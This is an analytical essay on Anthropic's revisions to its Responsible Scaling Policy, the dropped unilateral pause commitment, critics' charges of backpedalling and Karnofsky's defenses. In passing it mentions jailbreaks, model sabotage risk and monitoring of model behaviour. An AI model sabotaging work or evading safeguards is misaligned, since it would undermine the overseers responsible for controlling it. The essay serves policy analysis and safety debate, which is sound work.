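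The other two hopes mostly failed. Thresholds did little to build agreement about the risks, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments moved slowly, and Anthropic thought American federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for more capable models also looked harder for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's highest security level for model weights, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers and which RAND called "currently not possible."

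Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favor, because an outsider would have had more trouble noticing a quietly weakened standard than a removed promise.

### Tests that can't settle a threshold

Biology shows how a threshold can become useless as a signal. A made-up example shows why Anthropic learned so little once its models were passing most of the quick biology tests. Suppose that 99 percent of models able to help a novice build a weapon would pass a certain test, and that 90 percent of knowledgeable but harmless models would pass it too. Before the test, staff think there is a 20 percent chance that their model is dangerous. Afterward they should think the chance is

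- about 2 percent if the model fails
- about 22 percent if it passes

The test was useful while models were failing it, but staff learn almost nothing from it once every new model passes.

Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the question either, because newer models were out by the time they finished. If an older model helps novices, its successor probably does too, but if the older model doesn't help, the successor still might.

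Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. In early February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a subject similar to what it would have had to address if the model had crossed the threshold.

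In both cases Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by taking precautions. Karnofsky wrote that the company activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. So the old rule worked inside the company, where doubt was enough reason to add safeguards. Doubt was much less useful for persuading anyone else, because a government that hears "we can't rule it out" has little reason to impose heavy costs on an industry.

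Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to abandon a pause commitment, since a cautious company can treat an uncertain case as a dangerous one. Anthropic's argument depends on how burdensome that caution is. It could adopt ASL-3 as a precaution, but it did not think it could accept years of delay on the same kind of evidence while its rivals carried on.

### When a commitment gets work done

Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritized developing classifiers to block jailbreaks largely because of the policy. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners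 selling access to Claude ran the same protections. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities, but a public goal, with a Responsible Scaling Officer following it up, gave them a common reason to cooperate.

The classifier example is more convincing than Anthropic's earlier claim that the RSP had strengthened its security team, because a company has less commercial reason to build something that annoys paying customers than to improve its security. Karnofsky was less sure that the result justified the effort, since the same researchers might have done something more useful.

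One objection is that Anthropic built those classifiers under the old policy, when failure could have delayed a model. If the threat of delay motivated that work, similar work might not get done without it. Karnofsky replied that most of the pressure had come from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly backed the goal, and that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews would still motivate people. He compared the new approach to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. But he granted that it was an open question whether the new goals would be as powerful, and that people inside Anthropic were debating it.

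Karnofsky's example of a goal that worked less well was security for model weights. Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required protection even against technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, and he believed the company could probably have met that weaker standard without some of its most laborious measures.

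One of those measures limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. If a model's weights take up a terabyte, a thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to steal them. At a megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that the emphasis on weights had drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

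Anthropic settled the disagreement in version 2.2 of the policy, in May 2025, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company thought that large numbers of people were more likely to get unrestricted help with weapons through a jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. This argument concerned what the threat required, whereas Karnofsky's concerned what the company could manage. The two arguments may have supported the same change here, but they won't necessarily do so in other cases.

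Karnofsky concluded from these cases that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worth pursuing. This principle, though hard to dispute as management advice, has an obvious weakness as a way to set safety standards, because what a company can achieve depends on how fast it insists on moving. A company could meet an ambitious goal and its model could still be far too dangerous. The old policy started with the danger and set requirements to keep it low. Karnofsky accepted that the new one does not work this way. He said that he wanted the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain," since burdensome rules with modest benefits would distract safety staff and turn people against safety policies in general.

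### Out of reach, or out of reach at full speed

Karnofsky thought some of the old goals failed his test badly. The higher safety levels were vague, but people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves once models could help moderately resourced state weapons programs or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff had felt urgency about ASL-3, but with ASL-4, he wrote, they could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not take effect soon.

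RAND's remark that SL5 is impossible, which Anthropic cites as evidence, doesn't show that Anthropic's next security level was impossible. For its most capable future models, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4," one level down, and GovAI equates SL4 with the old ASL-4 security standard. Karnofsky's claim was more careful. He said only that the company could not reach the next level in time without slowing down a great deal, which is what the old policy had promised to do in that situation. The goal was out of reach only for a company that had already ruled out a long pause, so the argument depends on whether pausing unilaterally would be a mistake.

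Anthropic thought pausing alone would be a mistake, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. This is a forecast about competitors, and the company conceded in version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen." Karnofsky added that some companies not far behind would treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. He also thought a developer has more influence when it calls for everyone to stop while in the lead. He expected the public to see a pause as a false alarm, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but did not trust anyone to describe them accurately in advance.

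These arguments are serious objections to stopping for years regardless of what others do, but they are weaker against a shorter or conditional pause. Irving (2026) makes this point in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replying to a different opponent of pausing, the writer Scott Alexander. Irving describes a company that stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its example doesn't lead others to stop. Such a company loses some of its lead but can't lose all of it, because it decides how much to give up. GovAI also thought a pause could have been a credible signal that spurred others to act, although its researchers had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

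Anthropic later provided some evidence. At the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. According to his explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the weights and better alignment before it trained the model, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

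*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent after the news. One day's trading proves little, and we can infer almost nothing from a six-week delay about one lasting years. But the delay does show that a leading developer can stop for a while by itself and remain competitive.

Both sides can cite this episode. Karnofsky had argued that dropping the commitment to pause would leave Anthropic free to pause when that made sense. Anthropic spelled out this freedom in version 3.1 of the policy in April, and then used it. A critic can answer that the company also decides when it has done enough, since Amodei said the delay would continue if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. An if-then commitment would at least have given outsiders a published condition to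 compare with the decision.

Karnofsky had also written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's framework helped bring about its restrictions on Astra in August, which makes them a partial counterexample. Anthropic's delay does not count as one, because nothing in its policy appears to have required it.

The political part of the argument became outdated faster. In February, Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three causes of a structural problem with its old policy. By late November, Johnson described a midterm election shaped partly by a voter backlash against AI, and said the new Democratic majority in Congress had made regulating AI a priority. This supports Karnofsky's warning that nobody can write good rules for a world that changes so quickly. It also means Anthropic gave up a long-standing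 commitment partly because of conditions that began to change within the year.

GovAI complained in March that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should be campaigning much harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on using AI to build more capable AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports that position but is less impressed by the strategy of leading by example, because a company that races to set a good example also encourages others to race.

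### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky's most original argument is that the commitments made it harder for Anthropic to be honest with itself. If staff declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call.

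Such pressure can affect even people who don't want to deceive anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a real danger would do 100 units of harm, that acting in time would prevent it, and that the extra safeguards would do 5 units of harm. Careful staff should then act once they think the chance of danger is above 5 percent. If acting instead means a pause that does 60 units of harm, by the same reasoning they should wait until the chance is above 60 percent. They may not notice that the consequences of acting have raised the standard of evidence they use to judge whether the danger is real, especially when the evidence is as ambiguous as it was in biology.

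This mechanism is plausible, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic could make declaring a threshold crossed less burdensome, as it did in version 3.0, or it could give the decision to people who don't bear the burden. Taxpayers, for example, have a reason to understate their income, and governments usually respond with audits rather than concluding that the tax makes honest accounting impossible and should be voluntary.

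Karnofsky gave practical reasons for the limited role of outside reviewers in version 3.0. A reviewer would have access to secrets and great credibility, so the company would have little recourse against an unfair verdict. Suitable reviewers were also scarce, and many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and may donate to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. He supported starting external reviews as soon as possible but did not want to require them until models were much more capable. These obstacles were real but not permanent, since by November, Johnson reports, Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access as embedded evaluators.

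If independent assessors had found that a model had crossed the policy's threshold, Anthropic would still have faced a pause that its leaders thought harmful, and it could still have rewritten the policy. Removing the pause would also leave some of the pressure in place, because a company that announces its models are dangerous can still expect trouble from customers, regulators and, since the stock market listing, shareholders. Anthropic could have both softened the consequences of such a finding and had outsiders make it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure is therefore at least as good an argument for independent assessment as for dropping the pause. The argument for dropping the pause has to rest mainly on the claim that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good.

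### What version 3.0 put in place

Anthropic made the old promise most clearly in the summary at the front of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), where it committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. The 2024 footnote about rivals made the promise conditional, but Karnofsky admitted that the company had given people the impression of a firm commitment.

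GovAI describes the change as a reversal of Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them to the level it thinks safe only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any protections already in place.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set out its own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should do:

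| Ability of the AI system | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and propose ways to detect such threats early | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND SL4 |
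| Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models won't do this |
| Automating research, for example by fitting two years of AI progress into one | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor the company's own insiders could misuse the models, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

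The gap between the last two columns is the best evidence that Anthropic was candid. It has published a safety standard and told readers that it may not meet it. GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance for this reason. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and later invoke the exemption, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because invoking the exemption would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small.

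GovAI suggested that Anthropic could also have made more limited commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have required a pause or depended on what rivals did. Anthropic argued that some unilateral promises are unwise, but that doesn't explain why it made so few easier ones like these.

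Two new documents are meant to replace the old commitments. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals that Anthropic has promised to grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to find jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people who discover them. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic may change its goals, though it has said it will try not to lower them simply because it failed to reach them.

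The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report must assess the overall danger from the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic proceeds partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must describe those rivals' models and its own efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The report partly addresses Karnofsky's concern about honesty, because staff can now report a high risk without automatically stopping the company's work.

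The weak point is again who makes the judgment. Version 3.0 requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate top-tier research and also omits information readers need to judge the risk. If a less capable model posed a serious biological weapons risk, Anthropic could assess it without compulsory review. Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

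Anthropic also retained a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will hold back development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic requires "clear evidence" of its lead and "strong evidence" about its competitors, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It had already found it hard to decide whether its own models had crossed a threshold, and these rules require it to judge models that it can't test, including some that competitors haven't released.

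## The case that the lessons justify loosening after the fact

Most of the critics accept that a safety framework can change. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely, writing about a promise that Anthropic had dropped, thought it reasonable to update a framework in light of new information but asked for "a clear distinction between clarifying details and reneging on an earlier commitment." The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic has repeatedly reneged on commitments and described the changes as clarifications.

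### Fewer numbers after a year of experience

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on how they manage risk, objected to Anthropic's October 2024 policy soon after it came out. It thought Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and named safeguards with descriptions of the abilities it hoped to detect and the goals its safeguards should meet, and would show only later that it had met those goals. SaferAI called this a "trust us to handle it appropriately" approach. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced and Anthropic got better at managing risk, but saw it become less specific.

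SaferAI's main example was the trigger for ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic set in 2023 at a 50 percent success rate on its autonomy tasks. SaferAI contrasted this with the 2024 threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by automating an entry-level researcher's job or by speeding up effective scaling to about a thousandfold in a year. Scaling at that rate would set off Anthropic's old fourfold testing trigger about every ten weeks, since 4^5 = 1,024. The 2024 threshold still includes a number, but it is much harder to use as a warning. Testers can count the tasks a model passes before release, but someone has to forecast a thousandfold increase because it can't be observed until the year is well under way.

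SaferAI feared that Anthropic would loosen its standards as its models improved, especially under competitive pressure. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* also worried that employees would now design the tests as they went along and report to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release the model. The commenter accepted that some flexibility was warranted but called this "almost maximally flexible," and wished Anthropic had been plainer about weakening the policy.

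Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticized the October policy over the yellow line, agreed with SaferAI that the new policy was vaguer, but he didn't think the old one had really contained precise thresholds and safeguards. The 50 percent mark was precise, but Anthropic had applied it to five tasks that were only placeholders. The 2023 threshold for weapons already required judgment, since a model reached it by "substantially" raising the risk of catastrophe. SaferAI was also comparing thresholds for two different abilities, because the old one concerned a model that could copy itself and the new one concerned a model that could do AI research.

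These replies show that Anthropic gave up less precision than SaferAI thought, but they don't explain why its framework had fewer numbers after a year of testing. By June 2024 Anthropic was scoring its models on a coding test that it considered better than the placeholders, and it could have published the score at which it would become concerned.

### The missing list of security measures

Anthropic only summarized its ASL-3 security measures in its first policy because it was basing them on a RAND report that had not yet come out. It promised to publish "a more comprehensive list of our implemented ASL-3 security measures" once the report was out. RAND published the report in late May 2024. Anthropic replaced the policy more than four months later and disclosed four shortfalls that day, but did not mention the list among them. In October, Stein-Perlman compared the old and new policies and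 found that the list had never appeared.

Anthropic has a partial defense. It had set no deadline, and it had no ASL-3 model yet, so a list of measures already in place might have been short. Its October web page on planned controls also covered much of the same material. Stein-Perlman had forgotten about that page when he first commented, and called it "great" when he remembered. But the page was a non-binding description of plans, and Anthropic had promised a list of measures it had already implemented.

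Stein-Perlman also criticized the new security standard. In 2023 Anthropic had promised, for example, to keep a strict inventory of its software components, to let staff use model weights only through managed interfaces rather than by downloading them, and to limit queries for each set of credentials. In 2024 it promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," and listed what it would need to do to show this, such as modeling threats, following industry standards and planning audits. Stein-Perlman thought the 2024 version was closer to a discussion of security themes than to an if-then commitment.

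He said it was very far from passing the "LeCun test," named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist and prominent skeptic of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still work when carried out by someone who thought the danger was nonsense. A skeptic could satisfy the words "highly protected" with much weaker protections than an employee who takes the risk seriously would accept.

Another commenter changed his mind and agreed that Anthropic had been right to abandon some of the specific controls. He argued that the new text was more exact about which attackers the company had to keep out and how it would check that it could. In 2023 Anthropic had referred broadly to "non-state attackers." The new text named hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded about ten non-state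 groups with state-level resources and state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

Stein-Perlman accepted this argument. He now thought that a company would waste resources by tying itself to particular measures, because nobody knew which would turn out to be best. It should commit to a process instead, although a strong version of such a commitment would need outside auditors. He could still have complained that the standard, though clearer, had become narrower, at least on paper. In 2023 Anthropic had also promised "some defense against state-level attackers," and the new list left out the state attackers most likely to succeed.

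His condition about auditors led to another disagreement. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside body could currently do such an audit, and that METR had said as much about itself. Stein-Perlman answered that METR had been keen to try but lacked the necessary access and worked under confidentiality agreements. Someone from METR then said that METR was short of capacity, but that companies' limited willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle. METR was in a good position to know, and its answer weakens Anthropic's defense of the vaguer standard, because a commitment to a process is worth much less if only the company can see the process.

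### The dropped promise about ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3." In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Lovely looked for a definition of ASL-4 in the current policy and didn't find one, although Anthropic said it had "ruled out" the need for the ASL-4 standard for the model.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated." In October 2024 Anthropic had redefined its levels so that each number referred to a set of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define the next set in advance. The main version history on Anthropic's website didn't explicitly mention the dropped promise. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page, and Lovely updated the article to say so. A reader added that Anthropic had also listed the change in its changelog, and had replaced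 the old promise with one to redefine its thresholds after reaching a new level. Anthropic therefore disclosed the change, but in places where few people were likely to look.

After the article appeared, Anthropic told Lovely that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This reasonably answers the charge that it had left ASL-4 entirely undefined. But the thresholds alone don't fully meet even the narrower wording of the 2023 promise, which covered both the dangerous abilities and the tests that would warn of them. Anthropic hadn't published the tests because it had decided in October 2024 to stop fixing tests in advance for any level.

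When Lovely posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Obsolete asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it had adopted ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution without determining that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. This defense is weak. The point of the promise was to define the next threshold before Anthropic needed it, and a company that can't tell whether it has reached ASL-3 needs that definition just as much. A simpler defense is that Anthropic had amended the policy seven months earlier, before the promise came due.

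Lovely questioned what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that changes require approval by the board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That requirement answers the suggestion that the change was casual, but it doesn't provide public scrutiny. Lovely also reported that the Trust seemed to be behind schedule. TIME had written in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November, but the company's website still listed only four directors. Anthropic had not replied to a question about this by publication.

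Lovely wrote that Anthropic appeared to be keeping most of its commitments. When a forum reader mentioned that Anthropic had also weakened its security requirements about a week before the release, Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat.

### Why omissions matter

When Anthropic says that a three-month testing schedule made its teams rush, readers can ask whether that is true and whether six months is the right remedy. They can't question a change or a failure they don't know about. Anthropic drew no lesson from the missing security list, because it never acknowledged that the list was missing. Steven Adler made a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2025 list of changes.

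What a company chooses to list also affects how readers judge its whole record. Four minor shortfalls in a year is a good result for a new policy if the company checked every promise in it, but readers can't tell how good the result is if the company checked only some of them.

In this case, though, the omission was more likely a mistake than an attempt at concealment. Anthropic volunteered that a round of tests had finished three days late and that staff had not designed some tests around the safety buffer, neither of which outsiders could have discovered. But anyone could have noticed the missing list by comparing the policy with the company's website. A company trying to hide its failures would be unlikely to confess the secret ones and leave out a public one. Perhaps the reviewers concentrated on testing and didn't check every promise in the policy. That would be less damning, but it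 would also mean that their silence about the other promises is little evidence that Anthropic had kept them.

Some readers also wondered whom Anthropic was writing for. One noticed that the introduction to the October 2024 policy was more polished than the 2023 version and seemed designed to impress regulators. The new introduction opened with the benefits of AI, turned to Anthropic's leadership in safety, and then gave the company's view that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable," which the reader took as a warning against regulating too much. A company that is trying to persuade lawmakers has a reason to leave out awkward details, so the gaps in its account deserve more attention. The account may still be accurate, and Anthropic had always hoped its policy would influence the law.

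### How binding the policy was said to be

The objections became much sharper in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had "always intended for our RSP to be a living document." Some critics thought this rewrote history. In October 2024 Anthropic had called the same policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections. Outsiders had understood it that way too. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, described the policy in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as meaning that if Anthropic believed its tools' abilities had outstripped its control, "they would stop building them."

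The most specific testimony came from a reader of Holden Karnofsky's defense of the new version, who reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. The conversations began with the reader accusing Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise not to push forward the state of AI. The employees disputed that the company had made that promise, but said the RSP was an explicit commitment and that the reader should hold the company to it. The reader said Karnofsky's own comments, by contrast, had been clear and consistent.

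Karnofsky anticipated this complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. The first point is correct, since Anthropic called the 2023 version an early iteration and included a procedure for amending it. The second is overstated. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, and said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. It added the broader exception based on rivals' conduct in October 2024. Karnofsky's second "always" is therefore a minor example of what the critics were objecting to.

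His account of the idea's origins outside Anthropic was better supported. METR's 2023 introduction to these policies and Karnofsky's own primer for the Carnegie Endowment had both suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. But METR attached the demanding condition that a company using the clause should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

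The reader who had spoken to the employees said that, at most, they had told him or her that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looked like. None had said that the commitment depended on other companies making the same one, and the reader argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had intended it. Another critic had expected the company to adjust its safeguards but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether, and said that people had chosen careers partly because they relied on those commitments.

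Karnofsky answered that he had expected fundamental changes from the beginning, because other large projects he had worked on had ended up almost unrecognizable. He also asked for evidence of the broken promises. He suspected there was some truth in the claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. He had mostly seen one quotation from an Anthropic employee.

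That employee said critics were misusing the quotation, which came from a reply to someone who had claimed that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. The employee said that the text did make this clear, and that whether the company might later change it was a separate question. The critic still thought the RSP was not a real promise, because Anthropic could change it whenever it liked, and in practice would do so if its leaders didn't think a pause was a good idea.

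That goes too far, because people have to obey laws even though legislatures can repeal them. Anthropic's staff likewise did a good deal of work to meet the ASL-3 standard while it was in force. The private conversations cannot be checked, but the critics hardly need them. Anthropic's published descriptions were enough to make a reasonable reader think the commitment was firm, and Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. Still, the evidence does not show that Anthropic promised never to change the policy.

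*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about whether the company can still be trusted, also discusses how far Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to its promises. A promise to pause can attract recruits, allies and goodwill years before it requires any sacrifice. If the company then withdraws the promise, it keeps much of what it gained. The essay notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. He is therefore not responsible for making them, but his expectations are also weak evidence of what the company's leaders intended in 2023.

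Other critics attacked Anthropic's lesson about competitors, which was that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. One commenter replied that a developer who speeds up to match the least careful company is no longer careful. The best answer is that speed is only one part of caution, and Anthropic kept its existing protections when it dropped the pause. Another commenter questioned whether regulation was so far away. The European Union's Code of Practice already required signatories to proceed with a model only if they found its systemic risks acceptable. However, companies decide this largely by using their own safety frameworks, so the code constrained Anthropic's rivals less than the requirement suggests.

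One commenter was surprised that people had argued at such length without mentioning money. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and Karnofsky stood to gain through his marriage. These interests are a good reason to check Karnofsky's arguments carefully, but the arguments could still be right.

### The November 2026 statement

The criticism reached a much larger audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety with investors, staff and the public after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests.

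The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the center had led the statement and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, said the signatories disagreed on almost everything, but all saw a threat in any company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good." This is an accusation of rationalization,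 which could be true even if Anthropic's leaders believe everything they say.

According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center charged that Anthropic had weakened the RSP in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic did drop them, but "quietly" is the wrong word for that change, because the company announced it in a blog post and explained it in a published policy, and Karnofsky defended it at length in public. The word fits the ASL-4 promise better. The number and variety of signatures add no evidence about what happened, because most of the signatories had no inside knowledge.

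The charge about lobbying is harder to assess. A draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He still credited Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considered that culture inadequate.

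Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Amodei had defended the company's record a month earlier by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons and had turned away companies under Chinese state control. At the end of November Amodei announced the delay in pretraining the next model, but he did not present it as an answer to the critics. These decisions count against the claim that Anthropic puts growth ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. They don't address the narrower complaint about its pledges, because a company can show restraint when it chooses to and still have withdrawn a promise that others were relying on.

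## How to tell institutional learning from rationalization

Anthropic's critics and defenders often answer different questions. Critics ask why the company changed its policy, and suspect that money and competition drove the change, while defenders ask whether the reasons it gave are good. Motive and justification are separate questions, so answering one doesn't settle the other.

A person's motive for giving an explanation doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose a factory manager who hates losing production time cuts fire drills from once a month to once every three months, explaining that workers have heard the alarm so often that they ignore it. The explanation is self-serving, but it is still true if workers do ignore the alarm. At another factory, a conscientious safety officer makes the same change because the fastest evacuation on record came after an accidental three-month gap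 between drills. The officer believes the gap helped and would gladly run more drills, but the evacuation was fast because half the staff were on holiday that day and the stairs were clear.

Rationalization means giving a reason for a decision after reaching it on other grounds, whether or not the reason is true. The manager rationalized but had better evidence than the officer, who did not. People who work in the first factory should mainly care whether anyone still responds to the alarm. The manager's motive helps them decide how far to trust the next explanation, especially if it concerns something they can't see. Readers of safety frameworks likewise depend on the developers for many facts they can't see for themselves.

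### How people come to believe convenient reasons

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) uses a narrower definition that excludes deliberate lies. Under this definition, a person favors a conclusion because of something that isn't evidence for it, such as self-interest, and the same influence then biases their search for reasons. The paper's example is a woman who notices that a newspaper seller has given her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that he should be more careful, that his papers were wet last week, and that everyone keeps extra change, though she would have condemned a stranger for keeping the money.

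They suggest asking whether she would have kept her conclusion if these reasons hadn't been available, and whether she would have found the reasons good enough if she hadn't wanted the money.

The public record sometimes offers rough evidence of whether a company would have made the same decision without its commercial interests. One sign of rationalization is a conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it vary. For example, Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky gave different arguments for excluding sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, though both arguments could be sound. One sign of learning is agreement from people who don't share the company's interests. Zach Stein-Perlman criticized much of Anthropic's October 2024 policy but thought its six-month testing interval was fine for the time being.

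Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat neither question as decisive, because someone who is rationalizing may still find reasons that would convince a careful judge. They also warn that a quick accusation of rationalization can be a convenient way to dismiss an opponent.

Rationalizations usually sound reasonable because people have to convince themselves too. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) explains that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They don't notice that they are searching their memories selectively. In one experiment, researchers led students to believe that introversion helps people succeed academically. The students, most of whom were extraverts, came to see themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts, because their memories limited how far their view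 could change.

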